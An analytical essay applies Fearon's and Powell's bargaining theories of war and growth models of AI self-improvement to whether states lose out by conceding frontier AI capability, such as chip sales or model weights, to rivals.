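# Whether AI Self-Improvement Turns Small Capability Concessions into Decisive Advantages

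## What a capability concession is and why promises about it may not hold

Governments that lead in artificial intelligence have to decide how much of that lead to share with rivals. They can allow the sale of chips used to train AI models, let researchers publish their methods, or hand over a model outright, and they usually want something in return. The decision is harder for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) than for most sensitive technology, because AI already does some of the work of building better AI. A rival may therefore get far more out of a transfer two years later than on the day it happens.

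Suppose state A has the best models in the world and a rival, B, is about a year behind. They have a territorial dispute, and A's negotiators believe B would settle if A gave it a frontier model that A's developers have since replaced. A gives up little at first, because it keeps its newer models and gets its settlement. But B's engineers will use the old model to write code and run experiments, and in two years B may have something much better. B might then be able to demand more, and might have little reason to keep to the settlement.

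A's offer is a capability concession, meaning any act by which a state gives or sells frontier AI capability to a rival, or knowingly lets the rival gain it. By late 2025 the United States was making such a concession by letting Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told lawmakers that President Trump had opened at 50% and that he had countered with 15%. Files that a House committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of these chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more advanced, but selling them came up in Huang's interview only as a hypothetical. The share the two men negotiated may bear no relation to what the H200s will let Chinese developers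 build by 2028.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

B's promise to stick to the settlement might be worthless even if B's leaders mean it. The reason comes from a puzzle about why wars happen at all. Fighting is expensive, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two parties who have $100 to divide. They can go to war at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Because fighting is costly, war is worth only $30 on average to each party (half of $100, less $20), and both would prefer any split that leaves each of them with more than that, such as $50 to $50 or $69 to $31.

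Fearon finds two explanations for why states fight convincing. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by bluffing. This surely matters for AI, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the abilities of the models inside it. The second explanation is the one that bears on A's decision, and it would hold even if both sides knew everything. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, which can create a commitment problem. This arises when both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will gain power and cannot bind itself not to use that power to make new demands.

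Some arithmetic shows how this prevents a deal. Suppose two sides, A and B, have $100 to divide every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets all ten sums, with the same even odds and cost of $20 each. War now is worth $480 to each side, and an even split every year is worth $500, so both prefer the split. Now suppose that B's chance of winning will rise to 90% after the first year. From then on, a war over the remaining $900 is worth only $70 to A, and B would rather fight than leave A with more than $110. Even if B gives A all of the first year's $100, A ends up with at most $210, so it does better to fight at once. B would gladly promise the even split, since it too would rather have $500 than $480, but after the first year it will have no reason to keep that promise.

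If B's chance rises only to 55%, A does slightly better by bargaining than by going to war. A can then count on at least $385 from the later years, and the first $100 brings its total to $485. A shift in power therefore prevents a bargain only if it is large compared with the cost of fighting and comes before B can pay A for it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell finds the same pattern of large, rapid shifts behind three apparently different routes to war: attacks on a rising rival, attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that are themselves a source of power.

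This problem can arise even when no state is dishonest or bent on conquest. In Fearon's argument, the states fully understand each other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, though it may not expect an invasion. His historical example is 1914. Russia might have wished to promise Austria that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because everyone could see that Austria would have to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia had grown stronger.

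People often keep promises because they will need to deal with each other again, and states may do so for the same reason. Fearon illustrates the limits of this incentive with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because one who wrongly trusts the other may not survive. Similarly, if a lead in AI could permanently disable a rival, a state would have much less reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises.

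Supremacy in AI also looks like a prize that two states cannot split. Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not by itself make parties fight, because they could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the war. But the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result, so the problem is again enforcement.

### Concessions that add to the rival's strength

In the ten-year example B's power grew by itself, but when A makes a concession, A causes some of B's growth. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. Both countries wanted to avoid war, and Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have contributed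 to it.

Like those islands, frontier AI is useful in the next round of bargaining, but a state can concede it in more ways than it can concede land. It can hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can run and modify. It can share research methods, or let them leak, which helps the rival get more capability from the chips it has. It can sell chips, or let the rival's companies rent them in a third country. It can give the rival's companies and researchers network access to a model while keeping the weights at home. It can also pause its own development while the rival continues, which narrows the gap without transferring anything.

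American policy has dealt with several of these separately. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2025) asked for stronger export controls on computing power and restrictions on exporting certain model weights. In November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed rented chips with a rule that limits exports to data centres providing "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*). Methods are harder to restrict. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a steady flow of discoveries at every frontier company. A typical medium-sized discovery might let a developer achieve for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to adopt the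 Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficiency gains soon.

Sharing knowledge differs from ceding territory in ways that both help and hurt the giver. Finland loses an island when it cedes one, but when A copies a model to B, A keeps the model and can continue its own research as before. It loses ground only relative to B. But an army can retake an island, whereas nobody can make B's engineers forget a method or be sure that they have deleted every copy of a file. Other concessions are easier to withdraw, at least in part. A can cut off access to a model overnight and end its own pause at any time. It can't take back chips it has already delivered, but it can stop the next shipment, which gives B some reason to keep its promises.

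Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength. He adds that European powers did this when they acquired land, allowing their neighbours matching gains as "compensation". Because models can be copied, B could do something similar by sending A copies of whatever it builds with A's old model. B would give up less this way than by ceding a province. But A would have to know that it was getting B's best model rather than an older one, and B would have a strong incentive to withhold its best.

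### The self-improvement loop

Land and oil also make a state stronger, and states have bargained over them for centuries without every small transfer leading to disaster. The case for treating AI differently rests on a feedback loop in which AI capability speeds up AI research, which in turn raises AI capability.

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a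 third, and each is better than the last at building systems.

In Good's account, self-improvement begins only once a machine can outdo every human. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more widely, for everything from people doing nearly all of the research with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. His definition is more useful for A's decision, because an older frontier model can help with research even though it is far less capable than Good's machine. Under this definition, one can also accept that the loop exists and still expect rather little from it.

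The self-improvement loop may favour the state that is already ahead. Ord lists among the loop's dangers that it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Amodei makes the same point to argue for export controls. If only the United States and its allies have the chips for the most powerful models, he writes, there is "at least the possibility" that they could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems. A concession goes to the state behind, but the giver's own loop keeps running on better models, so it is not obvious that B gains on A at all in the long run.

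Amodei would probably reply that B does not need to overtake A. He argues that if China had enough chips to match the United States in AI, it could direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, and that together with its industrial base this could put it ahead overall. His argument rests more on China's other strengths than on self-improvement, and he has a commercial stake, though he denies that export controls are a way to avoid competition. Still, the argument shows that A can lose its advantage over B while keeping the better models.

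### The claim and the questions inside it

Together, the loop and the commitment problem lead to the very strong claim that no concession is worth making, however small it is and whatever B offers in return. On this argument, B's gain from any concession grows because capability helps produce more capability, and B cannot bind itself not to use the gain. A must then bargain with a stronger B, concede again from a worse position, and in the end accept whatever B demands. Before this worry was applied to AI, Fearon (1996) raised it about territory in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, and found that the outcome depends on how sharply a change in resources alters the odds of winning a war.

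The claim holds only if three separate things are true. The first is that the gap the concession changes keeps moving in B's favour. But perhaps B would have built something as good as A's old model within a year anyway, in which case the transfer saved it a year's work once and had no further effect. Or the model might speed up B's research just enough to keep B at a constant distance behind A.

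In the bargaining view, a gap in AI capability also matters only if it changes the chance of winning a war. A model that is excellent at AI research does not do that by itself. It has to lead to weapons, intelligence or industrial output, and the other side has its own, possibly including nuclear weapons. Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and stay in that position. If B could gain such a lead, a small push towards it could matter enormously. Otherwise, B might extract only slightly better terms even if A fell some way behind in AI.

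Finally, refusal or war has to be better for A than the concession. Whether it is depends on what B would do without a concession. If B would have lived with the existing situation, A can simply say no, and the commitment problem deprives it only of the settlement it might have had. If B would have gone to war, A has to compare the concession with a war, so refusing is much harder to justify. Most real cases lie between the two. According to the Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony in November 2026 while it waited to see how Washington would enforce its new chip rules, but kept open the option of retaliating if further curbs hurt its interests. If the United States held back more chips, it could therefore lose a supply of critical minerals, and that loss would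 come much sooner than anything China might demand on the strength of better AI.

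## Bargaining over things that change future bargaining power

In the model in Fearon's 1996 paper on territory, the usual result is a long series of small concessions without a war, and the places where small gains matter most in war are the least stable. Fearon points out that quite different outcomes seem plausible until one works through the incentives. States might go to war because neither can promise to stop at one demand. Borders might never move, because each state would refuse a first concession if it expected more to follow until nothing was left. One could even expect bargaining to be most stable where small gains matter most in war, since states would have the best reason to stand firm there.

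### The model

Two states share a territory, and holding all of it is worth 1 per period. State 1 has a share x and state 2 has the rest. In each period state 1 announces a new division x′, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. If state 2 accepts, both enjoy their new shares for that period, and state 1 makes another demand in the next. If it goes to war, one state eliminates the other and keeps the whole territory from then on. War also lowers state 2's payoff by c and state 1's by a separate amount. In the earlier example of the old AI model, state 1 would be B, and state 2 would be A, which has to decide whether to concede.

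The power function p(x) gives state 1's chance of winning a war, where x is the previous period's division. Fearon suggests thinking of state 1's demand as a land grab. If state 2 fights back immediately, state 1 has not had time to put the land to military use. If state 2 accepts the loss, state 1 will be stronger in the next period. A period is therefore as long as it takes to turn a gain into military strength. Neither state can bluff, because each knows the other's strength and costs.

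State 2 gives next period's payoffs a weight of δ, the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so holding the whole territory for ever is worth 10. Suppose also that state 2 is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble by its average payoff. It then accepts a demand x′ if

(1 − δ)x′ + δp(x′) ≤ p(x) + c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how well state 1 does out of the deal. State 1 gets the share x′ this period, and p(x′) is its chance of winning a war in the next. With δ = 0.9, the share has a weight of one tenth and the chance of winning has a weight of nine tenths, so state 2 cares much more about how the deal affects future wars than about the land. On the right, p(x) is state 1's chance of winning if they fight now. The last term is what state 2 gains by delaying war for one period. The delay saves state 2 c(1 −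 δ), because a later cost counts for less, and multiplying by (1 − δ) again spreads that saving over all future periods.

This rule looks only one period ahead because state 1 will again demand as much as it can get in the next period, leaving state 2 no better off than if it fought then. State 2 can therefore value the whole future after a deal as if a war were coming in the next period, even if none ever comes.

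### How the division changes over time

Let c = 0.5, so that state 2 loses half of what the whole territory yields in one period if it fights. In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a state with 60% of the territory has a 60% chance of winning a war. The rule then becomes x′ ≤ x + 0.005. State 1 demands another 0.5% of the territory each period, and state 2 accepts because the slice is not worth a war. If they start with half each, state 2 loses all its territory without a war after 100 periods.

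Fearon compares this with bargaining over something that has no effect on military strength. If state 1's odds of winning stayed at one half however much it held, it could demand 0.55 in the first period and get it. When territory brings strength, state 1 needs ten periods to get that much. So state 2 resists much more when it can foresee that its concessions will strengthen state 1. A more patient state would resist even more, and with δ = 0.99 the slices would be a hundredth of the size. But state 2 keeps conceding, because it cannot credibly threaten war over a small enough slice.

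State 2 eventually loses all its territory, but its shrinking share is still worth 4.5 to it, compared with 5 for holding half of the territory forever. Fighting in the first period would also give it exactly 4.5. The difference is small because most of the loss comes late, when it matters little to state 2. The first 22 periods carry nine tenths of the weight that state 2 puts on the future, and it still holds 39% of the territory at the end of them.

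The outcome depends heavily on how sharply a state's chance of winning a war responds to territory. Fearon describes this with the slope b of the power function. In the simplest version, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, except that p never goes below 0 or above 1. If b is 2, another 10% of the territory raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, as long as the two states are not too unequal. If b is 1/2, it raises it by only 5 points. International relations scholars call it offence dominance when b is above 1 and defence dominance when b is below 1. With δ and c as before, the outcomes are as follows:

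| Slope b | State 1 starts with 0.5 | State 1 starts with 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Settles at 0.6 | Settles at 0.6 |
| 1 | Has everything after 100 periods | Has everything after 120 periods |
| 2 | Has everything after 36 periods | Shrinks to 0.05 in 29 periods |

With a slope of 1/2, state 1's share of the territory approaches 60% from any start that leaves both states with something. State 2 loses strength more slowly than it loses land, so it becomes more willing to fight as it shrinks. With 40% of the territory, it would still have a 45% chance of winning a war. War is then worth 4 to it (4.5 minus the cost of 0.5), the same as keeping 40% forever, so state 1 can't take any more. If state 1 started with 90%, it would have to give land back, because state 2 would have a 30% chance of winning and would rather fight than accept 10%. State 1 ends up with more than half only because it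 makes all the demands.

With a slope of 2, the division could in principle stay at 0.45, but any small change from there leads to larger ones. Above 0.45, each gain in territory raises state 1's chance of winning a war by twice as much as it raises its share, so state 1 can demand a little more the next time. Below 0.45, state 2 would rather fight than accept its share. State 1 has to concede territory to prevent a war, but each concession weakens it and forces it to concede more. It ends with 0.05, which is so little that state 2 would lose as much by conquering it as the territory is worth. Whether state 1 starts with 46% or 44% of the territory can therefore decide which state survives.

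These straight-line functions are crude, but Fearon finds very similar results with smooth curves. In one of these, a state's odds of winning are the ratio of its resources to its rival's, raised to some exponent. A state with twice its rival's resources wins 80% of the time if the exponent is 2, and 59% of the time if it is 1/2.

As long as p(x) changes smoothly, war does not break out, however steep the slope. State 1 can always make some demand modest enough for state 2 to accept. Because war is wasteful, state 1 does better by making that demand than by asking for more and having to fight. Fearon proves this for both risk-neutral and risk-averse states. At worst, a steep slope alone causes the weaker state to disappear peacefully.

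### Different rules and more than two states

State 1 has an advantage because only it makes demands. To see how much this matters, Fearon considers other ways of bargaining that still let each state choose war in any period. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight with its current chance of winning than accept the current division forever. If war costs each state 0.5, a state is dissatisfied when its chance of winning exceeds its share by more than 0.05.

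With a slope of 1/2, neither state is dissatisfied when state 1 holds between 0.4 and 0.6. If bargaining is peaceful and the division moves steadily in one direction, it ends in that range under any of these rules. With a slope of 2, neither state is dissatisfied when state 1 holds between 0.45 and 0.55, but once the division has left that range, it keeps moving against the weaker state until little or nothing remains of that state. The contrast between the two slopes therefore does not depend on who makes the demands.

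The rules matter a great deal when p(x) = x, because then no state is ever dissatisfied. State 1 would be worse off if it started a war, but it still takes the whole territory because it moves the border and leaves state 2 to choose between accepting the new one and fighting. Fearon conjectures that if both states had to agree to every change, any division that left neither dissatisfied would last. This is probably closer to the position of a state considering whether to sell chips or hand over a model's weights. A can keep what it has by doing nothing, unless B can steal the weights.

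A steady stream of concessions can also keep the peace when the concessions are money rather than land. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) describes a weak state that pays tribute to a potential attacker. The attacker could take a single large payment and attack anyway, but a continuing tribute can deter it because an attack would end the payments. The payments may have to rise as they make the attacker stronger, but they need not rise forever. In one example, war would bring the attacker 1 per period if it had received nothing, and the tribute it can extract rises until it levels off at about 1.62.

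Schwarz and Sonin's result is less reassuring for risk-averse states. In one of their examples, each extra unit of tribute raises the attacker's gain from war by a whole unit, so its demands never level off. Each payment also hurts the weak state more than the last, and no peaceful bargain holds. Even risk-averse states avoid this problem in Fearon's model, probably because they divide a fixed territory and can lose only what they have, while the tribute in Schwarz and Sonin's model has no ceiling.

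Historians call piecemeal expansion salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) gives five conditions that make it attractive: retaliation would be costly, the victim is unlikely to reverse the seizure, small seizures are easy, there is more to gain afterwards, and the expanding state can calm fears about what it will do next. Calming fears plays no role in Fearon's model, because state 2 knows exactly what will follow. It becomes important when there are several possible victims.

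Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model an attacker and two victims who can resist effectively only if they fight together. If both victims knew that the attacker wanted to conquer them both, they would join forces at once. But the second victim may stay out if it believes that the attacker probably wants only the first, and the first then surrenders. This can become more likely as attacking becomes more costly, because the second victim may conclude that only a special grievance against the first could justify the cost. Suppose the attacker is known to gain more from conquering the first victim, and all combinations of gains consistent with this are equally likely. If an attack costs a fifth of the largest possible gain, the second victim has a two in three chance of being next. If it costs half of the largest gain, the chance falls to one in three. A model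 with two fully informed states therefore misses one way a concession can lead to disaster, which is that other threatened states may misread it.

### When bargaining ends in war

In Fearon's model, war breaks out between states that do not enjoy risk only if one of them is dissatisfied and something prevents the other from satisfying it with a small concession. The obstacle may be a sudden jump in p(x). Fearon mentions mountains, rivers, lines of fortifications and strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a little more land could bring a large military advantage. He also reports a suggestion that leaders may not think in smooth probabilities, and may instead believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would certainly lose if they gave up any more.

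Suppose state 1 holds half of the territory but would win a war 60% of the time. War is worth 5.5 to state 1 and 3.5 to state 2. Keeping half of the territory permanently is worth only 5 to state 1, so it will fight unless it gets more. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 60% for state 1 and 40% for state 2, worth 6 and 4, to war. But the border runs along a ridge, and state 1's chance of winning a war will jump as soon as it holds any land on the far side.

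State 2 can avoid war for now by offering a sliver of land beyond the ridge. It then keeps almost half of the territory for one more period, whereas war would give it 40% on average, a gain of 0.1. Delaying the cost of war by a period is worth another 0.05. But its chance of winning will be lower from the next period on, and the future from that point is worth 9 today, so a jump of one percentage point lowers its payoff by 0.09. If the jump is more than about 1.7 percentage points, the loss exceeds the total gain of 0.15, and state 2 prefers war to any concession. The permanent settlement would have suited both states, but state 1 cannot commit to stopping there once it has crossed the ridge.

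Surprisingly, a jump this small can cause a war that destroys a tenth of everything the two states have to divide. One reason is that state 1 makes all the demands and so takes everything that peace saves. Powell also considers the case where the state that has to concede makes the offers. It can then keep the savings, which compensate it for a much larger loss of power. In the ridge example, the jump would have to exceed about 11.7 points to cause a war. Who makes the offers matters because small jumps are likely to be common, as Powell notes about rivers and mountain ranges, and large ones are less plausible.

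Bargaining can also fail because some concessions can't be divided into small enough pieces. Fearon gives the example of nationalists who see no value in holding part of a region. Suppose state 1 again holds half of the territory and would win 60% of the time, but there is no ridge and its chance of winning rises by one percentage point for each additional 1% of the territory. State 2 would give up at most 1.5% of the territory to avoid a war, so if the smallest piece it can offer is 2%, they fight. AI concessions may vary a good deal in how divisible they are. A government can approve chip sales a few thousand at a time, but it is hard to hand over part of a model's weights in a useful form.

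Making concessions smaller helps only up to a point. However small the smallest possible concession is, a state that cares enough about the future will prefer war to making it, because it permanently changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon derives from this a version of the old idea that imbalances of power cause wars. When states are very patient and concessions have a minimum size, moderate imbalances risk war. Rough equality is peaceful because neither side is dissatisfied, and extreme inequality is peaceful because the little the weaker side still has is not worth a war.

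If neither state is dissatisfied, a lump or a jump preserves the status quo instead of causing a war. When p(x) = x, for example, state 2 would concede a slice of 0.005 but would fight rather than concede 0.01. If 0.01 is the smallest possible slice, state 1 demands nothing, because it would be worse off fighting, and the border stays where it is. So the argument that states will refuse every concession because they can see where it leads is sometimes right. It is wrong if the rival can seize small enough slices, and if the rival is dissatisfied, a firm refusal leads to war rather than a stalemate.

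Schwarz and Sonin show that even a state that would be worse off going to war can extract payments if it can take visible steps that might lead to war but probably will not. Their example is Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations for an invasion of England. The French did not take his threat to publish them all seriously, because doing so would have ruined him as well as embarrassed the king. He then published small extracts and hints, and France granted him an allowance and let him stay in England. In the same way, a state that does not want war might shift a border that would otherwise stay fixed by repeatedly creating a small risk of war. This is only one possible outcome of their model, which also has peaceful outcomes with other payments and some outcomes in which war occasionally occurs.

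### Shifts in power that come without a concession

State 1 has so far grown stronger only when state 2 let it have something. But states also rise for reasons of their own, such as faster economic growth, and Powell gives a general condition under which this must lead to war. Let M₁ be what state 1 could secure by fighting now, M₁′ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and M₂ what state 2 could secure now. Let V be the value of everything they have to divide, now and in the future. If state 1 is the rising state, bargaining breaks down when

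δM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side is the coming increase in what state 1 can secure by force, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows if the left side is larger.

Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, explains this as a problem of limited means of payment, like B's in the earlier ten-year example. State 1 can offer all of today's prize, but its offer for the future is limited to what will be left after it takes as much as it could win by force. If the total is less than M₂, state 2 does better to fight while it can. Anything that lets state 1 pay more at the start, such as the loans and foreign aid Powell suggests, makes peace easier.

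In the ridge example, V is 10, M₁ is 5.5 and M₂ is 3.5, so peace saves 1. Suppose now that state 1's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 77.2% by the next period whatever state 2 does. State 1 could then get 7.22 by fighting, which would leave at most 2.78 for state 2, worth 2.5 today. If state 2 also gets all of today's prize, which is worth 1, its total is 3.5, exactly what it would get by fighting now. If state 1's chance will rise above 77.2%, war is certain.

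An increase of more than 17 points in a single period is large, and Powell concedes that shifts of the necessary size may seem "substantively suspect". A state that sees a shift coming can usually offset some of it by spending more on arms. He also notes that existing models do little to explain where such rapid shifts come from. One possible source is a third state changing sides.

Krainin (2015) finds that fairly slow shifts in power can also cause a preventive war if they persist, and that the war may begin only after a delay. If state 1's chance of winning rises from 60% to 73% and then to 86%, neither step alone satisfies Powell's condition. But even if state 1 hands over the whole prize in both of the first two periods, state 2 can count on only 3.44 in total, less than the 3.5 it can get by fighting at the start. A state that checks only whether the next year's change is tolerable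 could therefore overlook an existing reason for war.

Powell treats this problem and Fearon's as two forms of the same problem, but they leave the declining state with different options. If its rival will grow stronger regardless, refusing concessions won't prevent that. The state must fight early or accept what the rival can give it early, unless the two can bargain over the growth itself, for instance by having the rival abandon a weapons programme. If the rival grows stronger only through concessions, the state can refuse them or make them smaller.

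Concessions also work differently. In Powell's model, a rising state can hand over the whole of today's prize without affecting the later odds of war. In Fearon's model, the concession is a source of strength, so conceding more makes the next round worse. This accounts for part of the gap between the 17 points that cause a war here and the 1.7 points that caused one at the ridge. Most of the gap comes from who makes the offers, since changing that alone raised the threshold from 1.7 to 11.7 points.

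When A hands B an AI model, A may face both problems in turn. Before the transfer, A can choose a weaker AI model or refuse altogether, as in Fearon's bargaining model. Afterwards, B may keep getting stronger through research that the AI model speeds up, and A can no longer prevent this by refusing B's next request. If B's gain keeps growing faster than A's own progress, the small step A chose could become the kind of shift Powell describes.

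## How self-improvement changes a gap between two developers

Whether B's gain from an old AI model keeps growing depends largely on how much better AI speeds up a developer's further progress. Most people who study this relationship want to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating, but the same mathematics also describes how the gap between two developers changes, at least if they work separately and under the same conditions.

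### Growth that depends on capability

Let Q be the capability of one developer's AI. For now, think of it as the amount of research the AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. The usual way to describe self-improvement is to let the speed of progress depend on Q:

dQ/dt = kQ^ε

The left side is the rate at which Q rises, and k sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent ε is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1% and nothing else changes. If ε is 2, a developer with twice another's capability adds capability four times as fast.

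A developer with twice the capability has to add twice as much to grow by the same percentage, which is why the threshold for ε is 1. If ε is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability increases, although absolute progress still speeds up as long as ε is positive. If ε is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as well.

Suppose k is 1 per year and Q starts at 1, so the developer initially grows at a rate of 100% a year whatever ε is. With ε = 0.5, Q reaches 2.25 after one year and 36 after ten, when its growth rate has fallen to 17% a year. With ε = 1, growth is exponential, and Q multiplies by 2.7 every year to reach about 22,000 after ten. With ε = 2, Q doubles in six months, again in three months, and again in about six weeks. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a single year, and Q grows without limit as the end of that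 year approaches. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Any ε above 1 produces a singularity, but with ε = 1.2 it takes five years.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term self-sustaining acceleration for a growth rate that rises in this way without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They describe growth with ε below 1 as "fizzling out", though a 36-fold improvement in ten years would still be enormous. They also stress that ε can change as AI improves, so a period of acceleration may not last.

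### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives ε from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

dQ/dt = aL^λ Q^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and a is a constant measuring its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, where researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The positive constant β accounts for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

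With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on Q is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues note that this exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort.

AI changes this because it can supply the labour. Suppose AI does all the research and C is the stock of chips it runs on. Since Q is the amount of research each chip can do, the total labour is C times Q. Putting CQ in place of L gives

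dQ/dt = aC^λ Q^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, aC^λ is the constant k from the growth equation, and ε = 1 + λ − β. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds λ to the exponent ε, but ideas also become harder to find, which subtracts β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Much of the literature uses a different number, r, for the returns to software research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Its example of an r above 1 is human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so each doubling of the population more than doubled the food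 it could produce.

In Jones's equation r equals λ/β, so it rises above 1 exactly when ε does. The two numbers are otherwise different. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a result that reduces here to

ε − 1 = β(r − 1)

An r of 1.2 therefore means an ε of 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only 1.02 if β is 0.1. Two people could agree about r and still disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate. ε determines how a gap changes as capability rises.

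Since λ is at most 1 and β is positive, ε stays below 2 in this equation. An exponent of 2 is therefore an extreme case, useful mainly because it keeps the arithmetic simple. The feedback could be stronger if better AI also brought in more chips or more money for research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several such loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength overcomes the diminishing returns to research.

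A single number for capability also omits differences in quality that more copies can't make up for. If Q measures only how much labour each chip supplies, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

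Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip does on tasks that AI can perform, from the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. The developer has to spread the same chips over more work if only the share of tasks improves. In the long run, the slower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. Ord regards the efficiency equation as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but the bound holds only if AI can already do every part of the research. A concession may therefore help B little if it provides more of what B already has in abundance, and a highly capable model is less useful to a developer with hardly any chips to run it on.

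### Two developers on the same path

Suppose that A and B both follow the growth equation with the same k and ε, and have no contact with each other, so B does not copy A's methods, buy its chips or hire its staff. B's speed of progress then depends only on its own capability. Once B reaches the level A has today, it will take as long as A did to reach every later level, so if B is 17 days behind today, it will always be 17 days behind.

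This is true in all three regimes, and more generally whenever the speed of progress depends only on capability, even if it is not a power of Q. Self-improvement cannot lengthen the time lag between two such developers, but it can change the size of the capability gap that the 17-day lag produces.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) illustrates this with the Tour de France, though its subject is the gap between rich and poor countries. Two cyclists riding 30 seconds apart at 36 kilometres an hour are 300 metres apart. When the road turns downhill and both speed up to 72, they are still 30 seconds apart, but the distance between them grows to 600 metres.

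The natural way to measure distance in AI capability is on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 is as far as going from 10 to 20. On this scale, the gap between A and B equals the time lag multiplied by the average growth rate over the stretch of the path between them. If the growth rate doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles.

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), American output is eight times British output, and both double about every 30 years. Britain therefore stays three doublings, or about 90 years, behind. If growth accelerates instead, and neither trade nor imitation helps the smaller economies, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output.

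Small gaps are more relevant to a small concession. If A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, with k = 1 per year as before, B is 17 or 18 days behind, depending on ε.

| Exponent ε | Time elapsed | B's capability | A's capability | Ratio of A to B | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 36 | 36.3 | 1.008 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 10 years | 22,026 | 23,128 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 2 | 2.21 | 1.11 | 2 |
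| 2 | 0.9 years | 10 | 19 | 1.91 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.95 years | 20 | 420 | 21 | 62 |

Amplification is the factor by which the gap, measured in logarithms, has grown. An amplification of 2 means that A leads by two compounded steps of 5% instead of one, and an amplification of 62 means that A leads by 62 such steps, which is a 21-fold lead. With ε = 0.5, the gap shrinks to about a sixth of its initial size, and A's initial lead becomes almost irrelevant. With ε = 2, the same initial lead becomes overwhelming in less than a year, although B is never more than 17 days behind.

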